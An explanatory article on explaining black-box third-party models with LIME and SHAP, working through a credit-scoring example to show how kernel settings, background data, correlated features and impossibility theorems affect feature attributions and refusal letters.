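# Explaining Black-Box Third-Party AI Models: SHAP, LIME, Attention and Their Limits

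## What it means to explain a model from outside

Explaining an AI model from outside means working out why it gave a certain output when you can't read its inner workings or can't make sense of them. Firms face this problem when they act on the output of a model that somebody else built. For example, a lender that buys credit scores sends an applicant's details to a vendor, whose model returns a score. The lender refuses applicants who score below its cut-off, and one of them asks why.

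In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on refusal notices. Forwarding the vendor's list of factors that lowered the score is not enough, because the lender made the decision and may have used other checks besides the score.

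The vendor's model is a third-party model, meaning that one firm builds and controls it and another uses it, often only by sending inputs and receiving outputs. It is also a black-box model to the lender, who cannot see its workings or cannot follow them. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that whether a model is a black box depends on who is trying to understand it. A twenty-line scorecard is clear to the vendor's staff but a black box to the lender, while a large neural network may be a black box to both.

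Each input to a model, such as income or bank balance, is a feature. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. It can take many forms, such as a similar past case or a simple rule. The most important form here is attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish such explanations from interpretability, which is a property of the model itself. A model is interpretable to the extent that a person can predict, audit or modify its behaviour from its structure alone.

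A made-up scoring rule shows what attributions look like. The applicant comes from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026). She is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. Suppose the vendor's model gives 2 points for every $1,000 of income, 5 points for every $1,000 in the account and nothing for age, and the lender's cut-off is 170. She scores 120, which is below the cut-off.

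| Feature | Her points | Average of all applicants | Difference | Average of those who just pass | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 100 | 160 | −60 | 120 | −20 |
| Balance | 20 | 40 | −20 | 50 | −30 |
| Age | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 200 | −80 | 170 | −50 |

The differences are attributions, and they are meaningful only relative to a comparison group. Compared with all applicants, she lost 60 points for her income and 20 for her balance. Her balance becomes the main reason if she is compared with applicants who just pass. The CFPB commentary accepts either comparison for choosing the reasons given in the letter.

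In both cases, subtracting 60 and 20 from the starting value of 200 gives her score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, defines a family of methods by this additive form. The explanation is a starting value φ₀ plus one attribution φᵢ for each feature present, and the sum approximates the model's output f(x).

The attributions so far describe local importance, which concerns one prediction. For an applicant with $80,000 of income and an empty account, the same model and the same average would give attributions of 0 for income and −40 for balance. Global importance describes many predictions together and is often calculated by averaging the size of a feature's attributions, ignoring their sign, over a large group of people. The lender needs local importance for its letter and global importance to decide whether to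 buy the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, that a feature can matter a great deal overall and hardly at all in a particular case, so neither kind of importance can be inferred from the other.

The real lender has no such formula, only the explanation that some procedure gives it. That explanation can seem good because it is faithful, meaning it matches what the model does, or because it is plausible, meaning people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes the two and calls it dangerous to conflate them. Its example is a text generator that learns from human-written justifications, whose output will sound right even though nothing ties it to the model's reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also defines plausibility as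 independent of whether the model's answer is correct.

If a lender's refusal letter gives a low balance as the reason, but the model gives no points for balance, the explanation is plausible but false. A true explanation can also seem implausible. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was an actual reason for the refusal, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness.

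### Four meanings of "which feature mattered?"

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) examines what it would take for a feature to be irrelevant. It gives several answers, and in ordinary data a feature can be irrelevant by one and not by another. For the lender, it is useful to separate four questions, two of which cannot be answered from the model's inputs and outputs alone.

The refusal letter depends on what the model used. A feature is irrelevant to the model if the other features alone determine the output for every possible applicant, as with age in the made-up rule. A feature is locally irrelevant if changing it slightly from one person's value leaves the output the same. If the vendor stopped giving points for balances above $20,000, the balance would be locally irrelevant for somebody with $40,000 but highly relevant for the applicant with $4,000. When she asks the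 lender "did my balance count against me?", she is asking about the software, so nobody needs repayment records to answer her.

What causes people to repay is a question about the world rather than the model. A healthy account balance might make default less likely by cushioning a bad month, or it might merely be a sign of steady habits. Raskutti and colleagues call a feature causally irrelevant if setting it to a different value by intervention would leave the distribution of outcomes unchanged. A model can rely heavily on a causally irrelevant feature, or rely little on one with a large causal effect. *FADO* (2026), which presents a method for estimating such intervention effects, includes an example of a feature with low importance under a version of SHAP but a large causal effect on the outcome. Association differs from both causation and reliance. Income may be associated with repayment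 and still add nothing to a forecast once the balance and the job are known.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare a bank with a cancer laboratory to show why it matters who is asking for an explanation. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know about the bank's particular model, while a biologist uses a model only to learn which genes drive the response to a drug. In their simulation, 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response. They applied two versions of SHAP to a model of the data, and the version that shares credit among correlated genes found more of the 40 than the version that credits only genes the model relied on. Sharing credit therefore suits the biologist, but it could lead a bank to cite a factor in a refusal letter that the vendor's model never used.

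A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what change would alter the decision, which may matter more to her than the reasons for it if she wants to get the loan next time. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the standard example, in which a person with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. This kind of explanation depends on the cut-off as well as the score. In the made-up rule, the applicant is 50 points short, and she could close the gap with $10,000 more in her account or $25,000 more in yearly income. Compared with all applicants, her income counted against her more than her balance did, but the balance may well be easier to raise.

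US credit law developed around "principal reasons" rather than counterfactuals. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) shows that the two serve different purposes. A principal reason such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" serves to justify the decision and need not reveal how much more income would have been enough. A counterfactual is practical guidance, so it has to give that amount, but it may leave out a factor that weighed heavily against the applicant and that she cannot easily change.

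A change that flips the decision doesn't necessarily make an applicant more likely to repay. The applicant could borrow $10,000 from her brother, leave it in the account for a month and get approved. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) gives a hiring example. A master's degree is a cause of being qualified, while activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is an effect of it. Advice to be more active on GitHub might get a candidate past the model without improving the candidate's skills. The paper therefore distinguishes methods that look for any change that reverses the decision from methods that aim to improve the applicant's actual qualifications.

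Finally, the lender may want to know whether the decision was right, including whether she would have repaid. Even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't help much, because it can faithfully describe a mistake. Afroogh and colleagues define a model's accuracy as how often its predictions are correct, however it reaches them, and verification as experts testing predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Neither requires an explanation of the model. The lender never sees whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it can only look at people it accepted, ideally some with scores close to hers. It also has to judge whether it should hold a particular factor against anyone, and it can't determine that from repayment figures.

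### What the vendor lets the lender do

The choice of method depends first on access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define "black-box access" as the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyse what comes back. White-box access extends to the system itself, including its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. They add "outside-the-box" access, which covers things like training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. A buyer of scores often has less than black-box access, because it sees outputs only for its real applicants. The table therefore starts below black-box access, and each row lists what the added access makes possible.

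| What the lender has | Methods this allows |
| --- | --- |
| Final decision only, for real applicants | Comparing refusal rates between groups of applicants |
| Numeric score, for real applicants | Seeing how far each person fell from the cut-off; fitting a simple imitation of the model to past scores |
| Unlimited queries with inputs of its own choosing | LIME; the model-agnostic form of SHAP; searching for counterfactuals |
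| Weights (the model file) | Fast tree SHAP, if the model consists of decision trees; attention analysis, if it is a transformer |
| Training data and outcomes | Comparing predictions with what later happened; checking the data for errors and gaps; retraining without a feature |

LIME and the model-agnostic form of SHAP work by sending the model many altered versions of a case and recording the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues allow the output to be a probability or a bare yes or no, so a service that returns only decisions is enough, provided the lender can query it freely. The practical obstacle is the number of queries. In one of their timing tests, LIME used 5,000 samples to explain a single prediction, which took under three seconds on a laptop that held the model. At that setting, a lender that pays for each score would pay for 5,000 of them to write one letter. And if the vendor calculates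 scores from its own files on named people, the lender can't submit an invented applicant.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes the fast form of SHAP for decision trees. The method follows the branches of every tree in the model, which makes it exact and quick but requires access to the trees. The vendor could run it and pass on the results, but the lender could not reproduce them. Attention analysis reads numbers from inside a language model, so it also requires access to the internals or a vendor willing to export them.

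The last row of the table doesn't automatically come with the one above it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that even white-box access typically excludes the training data. But a lender can assemble some of what that row lists without the vendor's help, because it holds its own customers' repayment records.

### Where the methods came from

LIME appeared in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, both from the University of Washington. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a persuasive demonstration of LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic, a problem the accuracy figure had not revealed. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

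Lundberg and Lee then showed that LIME and five other methods shared the same additive form, and they used the Shapley value, a rule from 1950s game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, to determine the attributions. Attention, by contrast, is part of the language model itself, a set of weights that set how much the representation of one token (a word or piece of a word) draws on another's. From the mid-2010s, researchers displayed these weights as heat maps over the text and read them as a sign of which words mattered.

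Government funding and regulation helped the methods spread. In 2016 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started a programme on explainable AI, which Afroogh and colleagues credit with bringing post-hoc methods into the mainstream. The European Union adopted its data protection law, the GDPR, the same year. Lawyers disputed whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation, but firms began to treat explanation as a compliance matter.

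Explanations that name a few features also had commercial appeal. Barocas and colleagues observe that they let a firm use as complex a model as it likes and keep it secret, while software generates the reasons automatically in a form that appears to satisfy the law. According to Günther and colleagues, SHAP is popular because it is easy to use and works with any model.

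## How LIME and SHAP calculate importance

LIME and SHAP differ in which altered versions of a case they send to the model and in how they turn the resulting scores into attributions. A made-up model small enough to check by hand shows these differences. It has two features, each either 0 or 1. I is 1 if the applicant has a steady income, and E is 1 if she is an existing customer.

score = 0.2 + 0.3·I + 0.1·E + 0.2·I·E

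The last term is a bonus for having both, so the effect of one feature depends on the other. Half of all applicants have a steady income, half are existing customers, and the two are independent. The average score is then 0.45. This applicant has both and scores 0.8.

### LIME fits a simple model around one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate the black box on inputs close to a single case. It reports the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

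The software first translates the case into simple yes-or-no features. In a text, each feature is whether a word is present. In an image, it is whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out. In a table of numbers, the software splits each column into ranges, so an income of $50,000 might become "income between $40,000 and $60,000", which is 1 for anyone in that range and 0 for everyone else. This step limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Hiding patches of the picture one by one will never show that the tint was the reason.

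Next comes the perturbation. The software creates thousands of altered cases, picking a range at random for each feature separately and then a value within that range, and it sends all of them to the model. Each altered case z then gets a weight according to its distance D from the real case x:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Statisticians call this function a kernel and σ its width. With a small width, only near-copies of the real case count for much. Finally, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

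Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the black box's score for the altered case, z′ is the same case written as yes-or-no features, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the original paper, the penalty limits the explanation to at most K non-zero coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues pick the K features with lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit their coefficients by ordinary least squares.

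The made-up model allows only four different cases. The last column shows the weights that LIME's default width produces.

| Steady income | Existing customer | Score | LIME's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.64 |
| No | No | 0.2 | 0.41 |

A steady income adds 0.5 to an existing customer's score (from 0.3 to 0.8) but only 0.3 to a new customer's (from 0.2 to 0.5). A linear surrogate has only one income coefficient, so LIME gives a weighted average of the two effects that depends on the kernel width. If all four cases have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.4 for income and 0.2 for being an existing customer. As the kernel narrows, they approach 0.5 and 0.3. The default width gives about 0.42 and 0.22.

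All of these values accurately describe the model. This applicant would lose 0.5 if she lost her steady income, while 0.4 is the average effect of a steady income on everybody. But the printed explanation doesn't show which mixture it contains, so a lender that reads "income: 0.42" can easily mistake it for a fact about the applicant alone.

### The default settings and the charge that LIME is ad hoc

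The LIME documentation lists the settings that the Python software uses unless somebody changes them. For tables, they are as follows.

| Setting | Default | What supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered cases | 5,000 | More cases give a steadier answer, but the figure is a convention |
| Ranges per numeric feature | 4, each with a quarter of the training data | Convention |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | Distances grow with the number of columns, so the width should too; the 0.75 is a convention |
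| Distance | Euclidean (straight-line) | Standard choice |
| Final fit | Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients | Almost identical to ordinary least squares with 5,000 cases |
| Features reported | At most 10 | Readability |

For images, the same software uses 1,000 altered cases, a width of 0.25 and cosine distance, although the original paper suggested straight-line distance. SLDS-LMU's *LIME and Neighborhood*, a textbook chapter on these choices, describes the distance measure as the least arbitrary of them.

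Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out mathematically what the default version for tables computes. Their formula for the weights has 2σ² in place of σ², and the squared distance is the number of features on which the altered case falls outside the applicant's range. (They give the width as √(0.75 × columns), about 15% wider than the documentation's.) Under this formula, LIME is less local than its name suggests. At the documented width, an altered case that falls outside the applicant's range on every feature still gets 41% of the weight of one that falls within it on all of them, however many features the model has. LIME also draws the altered cases from the training data's overall spread, so most of them are not especially close to her.

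Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights, loss and penalty are chosen "heuristically", and Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, make a similar complaint about how it samples cases and defines a neighbourhood. The number of ranges LIME splits a feature into, for example, can change the result considerably. Suppose a scorecard gives 2 points for every $1,000 of income, incomes in the population are spread evenly from zero to $100,000, and an applicant earns $45,000. With four ranges, she falls into the one from $25,000 to $50,000, and Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives her income a coefficient of −33 points. With five ranges, she falls into the middle one, the ranges above and below her cancel out, and the coefficient is zero, even though the model and her income are the same.

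Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect in an experiment with ten features, where increasing the number of ranges from four to five brought all the coefficients close to zero. On a model trained on wine data, they also found a feature whose coefficient changed sign as the kernel width varied. They advise against narrow kernels for this reason, and consider the default width satisfactory. At very narrow widths, the ridge penalty, which is harmless at ordinary widths, also starts to outweigh the few cases that still have meaningful weight. This shrinks every coefficient towards zero, so the software would never reach the 0.5 and 0.3 of the made-up example.

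Because of the ranges, two people who fall into the same range on every feature get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if their scores differ. A difference of a few dollars can lead to a quite different explanation if it crosses a boundary between ranges.

Still, this criticism applies more to LIME's settings than to its procedure. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that with enough altered cases, the explanation converges to a definite value. If the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, though the proportion depends on the ranges and can be zero. Features that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. LIME can also report R², which measures how well its surrogate fits the altered cases, with 1 being a perfect fit. In the made-up example, R² is high, at about 0.96, but the surrogate predicts a score of 0.77 for the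 applicant instead of 0.8. The 0.03 difference is part of the bonus for having both features, which a linear surrogate cannot represent.

### SHAP divides the score between the features

SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", applies Shapley's rule for dividing a joint gain. For every group S of players there is an amount v(S) that the group could have earned without the others. The rule adds the players one at a time, in every possible order, and pays each player the average of what its arrival added. In SHAP the features are the players, and v(S) is the score that the model would give if it knew only the features in S. The attribution of feature i is

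φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all groups of features S that leave out i, where |S| is the number of features in S and M is the total number of features. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

If we know nothing about the applicant, the best guess at her score is the average, 0.45. Knowing only that she has a steady income raises the guess to 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8, since she may or may not be a customer. Knowing only that she is a customer raises it from 0.45 to 0.55. Knowing both raises it to 0.8.

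| Order | Income adds | Customer adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Customer first | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.125 |

The attributions add up to 0.35, the gap between 0.45 and 0.8. They are roughly half of LIME's coefficients because the two methods make different comparisons. LIME's 0.42 compares having a steady income with not having one, whereas SHAP's 0.225 compares the applicant with an average person, whose value for steady income is halfway between the two. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) points out that if the user switches off LIME's ranges, a LIME coefficient becomes a slope per standard deviation of the feature, so its size is not comparable with that of a SHAP value.

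The main argument for SHAP is that Shapley's division is the only one that satisfies a certain set of rules, or axioms. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) lists four. Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the gap between the score and the average. Symmetry means that two features that add the same amount to every group get the same attribution. A dummy feature, which adds nothing to any group, gets zero. Linearity means that if the vendor's score is the sum of two models' scores, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for those two models. Lundberg and Lee use a slightly different set, which includes consistency: if the vendor changes the model so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group, its attribution must not fall.

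These axioms are guarantees about v, which has yet to be defined, and not directly about the vendor's model. The model needs a complete application, so it can't score a person whose customer status is blank. The 0.65 above came from filling the blank with other applicants' values, scoring each version and averaging the scores.

### Which people stand in for the missing values

SHAP's background data are the reference cases that supply those values. According to the SHAP documentation, the background can be the whole training set for small problems, while for larger ones it suggests a single reference case or a summary of the data. The choice changes the attributions even though the applicant and the model stay the same:

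| Background data | Starting value | Steady income | Existing customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four combinations, equally common | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| Everybody has a steady income; half are customers | 0.65 | 0 | 0.15 |
| One person with neither | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The second row could easily occur in practice. Suppose a lender markets only to salaried staff and uses its own applicants as the background because the vendor won't share the training data. The lender would find that steady income had no importance, even though the model gives as much as 0.5 for it. Everyone in the comparison has a steady income, so it can't account for any difference between the applicant and the rest.

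*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) recommends the kind of comparison in the third row, with one explicit reference case. It calls this method Baseline Shapley and gives a separate uniqueness proof for it. The reference case is hard to choose. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) notes that people often use zeros or the average of the data, and zero income is a strange standard for a loan. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) prefers to start from the average output over many people because a single reference case can be arbitrary. For a refusal letter, a lender could defend comparing the applicant with either all applicants or those who just passed, but it would have to pick one before it saw the results.

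Summarizing the background data can also introduce errors. Patel used the records of 40 real people as the background for an income model because the data stored occupations as code numbers. Averaging the codes within a cluster would have produced a fractional code, which the model would have treated as no occupation.

A feature's attribution also depends on how common its value is among the reference cases. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, a model adds two features with equal weight, and a person with the same value on both can still get a larger attribution for the one where that value is rarer. They regard this as a breach of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, think it is correct, because the rarer value does more to separate the person from the average. Their answer is convincing as an explanation of why this person's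 score is unusual, but it would mislead somebody who wants to know how many points the model awards for each feature.

### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and the cost of exact answers

Shapley's formula uses v(S) for every group of features, and M features form 2^M groups. Ten features form 1,024 groups, and twenty form about a million. Exact calculation is therefore practical only for models with few features, unless the model's internal structure allows a shortcut. The R package *kernelshap*, for instance, calculates exact values by default only for up to eight features.

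KernelSHAP, the version that works with any model, gets around this with a regression much like LIME's. Each row of the regression is a group of features, the outcome is v(S), and the coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if each group gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of different groups of that size. With ten features, a group of one gets 70 times the weight of a group of five. Very small and very large groups count most, because they show a feature's effect almost alone or on top of almost everything else. The empty group and the full group get infinite weight, which forces the attributions to start at the average and end at the applicant's score.

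In the two-feature example, the regression has to fit 0.20 for income alone and 0.10 for customer status alone, but the two attributions must total 0.35. The individual values add up to only 0.30, and splitting the missing 0.05 equally gives 0.225 and 0.125, the same numbers as before. Lundberg and Lee's method is less ad hoc than LIME in the sense that these weights follow from the axioms, while LIME's kernel width is set by convention.

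With many features, KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the groups. According to the documentation, the default sample is 2,048 groups plus twice the number of features, or 2,088 for a model with twenty features. A lender would have to buy more scores than that, because each group needs one score for every person in the background. Patel used 1,500 groups and 40 background people, which required 60,000 scores for one explanation, compared with 5,000 for LIME. With the default sample, twenty features and 100 background people, one explanation would require 208,800 scores.

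Since version 0.47, KernelSHAP has by default kept only the ten most important features. If a vendor's model has 25 features, at least fifteen will show an attribution of exactly zero, even though some of those may well have influenced the score.

TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for decision trees, avoids evaluating every group of features separately. A tree checks a few features in turn until it reaches an end point with a score. Features that aren't on the path to an end point can't affect whether a person arrives there, so the algorithm can treat huge numbers of groups as identical.

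The SHAP documentation for TreeSHAP describes two ways of handling absent features. The "interventional" method fills them in from background data, for which the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 samples. The "tree path dependent" method needs no background data. When a tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went down each. By default, the software uses the interventional method if the user supplies background data and the tree path dependent method if not. Two analysts with the same model file can therefore get different attributions for the same applicant if only one of them supplies background data.

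The units can differ too. For many tree models, TreeSHAP explains the raw output, which is often the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 0.8 becomes 1.39 in log-odds, and an attribution of 0.3 does not mean 30 percentage points. A vendor that passes on SHAP values needs to tell the lender which scale they are on.

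### When two features go together

So far, steady income and customer status were independent, so knowing one gave no information about the other. Real features are rarely independent, and when they are correlated, there are two ways to fill in the missing values. Researchers have argued since 2019 about which is correct, and Amoukou and Brunel still described the debate as open in 2026.

An even simpler model is score = 0.2 + 0.6·I. Its inputs also include a feature C, which always has the same value as I but doesn't affect the score. C might record whether wages arrive in the applicant's account every month. Half of the applicants have both and half have neither, so the average score is 0.5, and an applicant with both scores 0.8.

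Marginal SHAP fills in the absent features with values from the whole background, regardless of the known features. If only C is known, it draws income from everybody, so the expected score stays at 0.5. Conditional SHAP uses only values from people who match the applicant on the known features. Everybody with C = 1 has a steady income, so the expected score rises to 0.8 once C is known.

| Version | Steady income | C, which the model ignores |
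| --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal SHAP | 0.30 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In their original paper, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally. Because the conditional version is hard to calculate, they approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which gives the marginal version. Most KernelSHAP users therefore get this approximation rather than SHAP as originally defined.

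Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version, used as a stand-in for the conditional one, is the correct choice. In their first example, which has the same structure as the one above, the conditional version gives credit to the ignored feature. They distinguish a feature in the world from an input to a piece of software. A steady income may go together with regular wage payments, but an engineer can change one field and leave the other alone. Explaining the software means finding out what happens to the output when somebody sets one input and lets the others vary as they normally do. This is an intervention on the program, which is why the documentation calls the marginal version "interventional". It requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer. They also warn other researchers against "improving" SHAP with better approximations of the conditional version.

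Aas and colleagues had proposed such an improvement. They think v(S) should be the best prediction of a person's score when only the features in S are known, using everything that can be inferred from them about the other features. They say that treating features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

A second reason to use the conditional version is that the marginal version creates people who can't exist. In the example, it scores applicants with a steady income and no wage payments. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives a case from census data where the procedure may combine "never married" with "husband". LIME also creates such people, because it draws each feature separately. Patel notes that if a table has one yes-or-no column for each occupation, LIME will produce people with two occupations or with none. Nobody trained or tested the model on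 such people, so its scores for them may be meaningless. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) goes furthest and claims "compelling evidence" against any explanation that relies on inputs outside the range of real data.

If the vendor adds a rule that subtracts 0.4 from the score of anybody with a steady income and C = 0, every real applicant keeps the same score, because no such person exists. Marginal SHAP nevertheless moves from 0.30 and 0 to 0.20 and 0.10, because some of its invented applicants trigger the rule. Conditional SHAP stays at 0.15 each. Someone on Janzing's side can reply that the program now does respond to C, and that the attributions correctly reflect this. The disagreement is about whether a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is part of what the model does. This hardly matters to a lender writing to a real applicant, but it matters to one worried that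 strange or mistyped data might reach the model.

Sundararajan and Najmi criticize the conditional version on practical grounds. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available features. Conditional SHAP gave attributions to the other seven as well. When they added a tiny amount of random noise to the data, all ten features got the same attribution, because no two patients now shared an exact value of any feature. Knowing one feature was enough to identify the patient, so the expected output became the model's output for that patient. The first feature in each ordering therefore received the entire attribution, and each feature came first equally often. Analysts can avoid this by counting near matches as matches, or by assuming a particular distribution for the data, as Aas and colleagues do, but each fix gives different attributions.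 Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that SHAP has so many versions that the proof of uniqueness loses its meaning.

Conditional SHAP may give a large attribution to a sensitive feature that a vendor deliberately left out of a model, wrongly suggesting that the vendor used it. Chen and colleagues see the same property as useful. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from the health records of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some importance because it was correlated with features in the model, such as waist circumference. This could help an auditor find stand-ins for a forbidden feature, although Chen and colleagues point out that an ordinary check of correlations would find them too.

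They argue that the right version of SHAP depends on the purpose. For loans they prefer the marginal version, which they tested on data from LendingClub, a site where people borrow from one another. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, set them to the average one after another, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much faster with marginal SHAP. But the test favoured marginal SHAP because the model was linear. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value is the amount the prediction changes when that feature is set to its average, so ranking by it was almost certain to do better.

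*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects more broadly that explanations "true to the model" separate the model from the setting in which people use it, so they are little help in judging how it affects a real population. A lender could accept this and still use marginal SHAP for its refusal letters, because US rules require the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and a model that ignores C didn't score it. Measuring the model's effect on a population is a separate task that requires comparing outcomes between groups.

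*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which counts a feature's total effect on the score, including effects that run through other features. If a steady job leads to a larger account balance, and the model uses only the balance, the job gets credit for its indirect effect. The method can also separate direct effects from indirect ones. But the user has to supply the causal relationships, and a lender would rarely know them for every feature of a bought model.

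No version of LIME or SHAP fully solves the problem of correlated features. In a case study of heart attack patients, *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) found that the results of both methods depended heavily on correlations between features and on the choice of model.

### What the numbers can settle

When marginal SHAP is calculated exactly against a stated background, the starting value and the attributions add up to the model's score, so nothing that moved the score is left out. LIME does not guarantee this, as the 0.77 showed. If the model is linear, each attribution is the model's coefficient for that feature multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. A lender with query access can therefore check a vendor's claim that its model is a simple scorecard.

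A non-zero exact marginal SHAP value also shows that the model uses the feature, because swapping the value of a feature the model ignores never changes the score. So if a vendor says that its model doesn't use postcodes, and the exact attribution for postcode is 0.04, the vendor is wrong. But the postcode may have made no difference to this particular applicant. Amoukou and Brunel show that SHAP can give non-zero attributions to features that matter only in a part of the model that the case never reaches. For example, if a model has one formula for tenants and another for homeowners, a tenant's attributions can include features from the homeowners' formula, because SHAP changes the tenant to a homeowner in some of the versions it scores.

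A feature can have an importance of zero even if the model uses it. This can happen when everyone in the background data has the same value as the applicant, when positive and negative effects cancel out, or when the software keeps only the top ten features. Before relying on a zero, the lender would have to vary that feature and check whether the model's score changes.

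## What mathematical proofs show about attributions

An exact SHAP value measures how far a feature moved a score from an average. People often read it as a prediction of what the model would do if the feature changed. For example, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied which patients cancer trials should admit, and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites this as a conclusion that attributions can't support without further assumptions about the model.

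### Different models with the same attribution

Their theorem covers every method with two properties. Completeness is another name for Shapley's efficiency axiom, which fixes the sum of the attributions:

φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, a linear method, as defined here, gives each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP is complete and linear. So is Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a reference case to the case being explained. LIME is not complete.

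If a model has only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(x) minus the average of f. Suppose a vendor's score depends only on income, incomes are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, and the applicant earns $50,000. Each row below is a different model the vendor might have.

| Score at $40,000 | Score at $50,000 | Score at $60,000 | Average score outside this range | Attribution |
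| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 100 | 110 | 125 | −20 |
| 110 | 100 | 90 | 125 | −20 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 125 | −20 |
| 90 | 100 | 110 | 75 | +20 |

In every row, the one-fifth of applicants who earn between $40,000 and $60,000 average 100 points. If the others average 125, the overall average is 120 and the attribution is −20. A raise would help the applicant under the model in the first row, hurt her under the second and make no difference under the third. The model in the bottom row gives her and applicants with similar incomes the same scores as the model in the first row, but her attribution is +20.

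Bilodeau and colleagues proved the general result that, for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a model that has both. They build it by keeping the desired behaviour near her and choosing the scores further away so that the average produces the desired attribution. Linearity lets them use the same construction with many features, because the model they build can depend on just one.

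They then treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the score rises with income near this applicant, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it among all models for which the alternative is true. The theorem states that

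specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The proof takes a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution. The user can't tell them apart, so she rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both. Specificity is then at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p, so their sum can't exceed 1. Tossing a coin also reaches that limit, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that the background data include people outside the range in question. It also assumes that the vendor's model could be any function in a rich class, including functions made of a few straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks form such a class. Linear models don't, which is why a user can recover their slopes from SHAP values.

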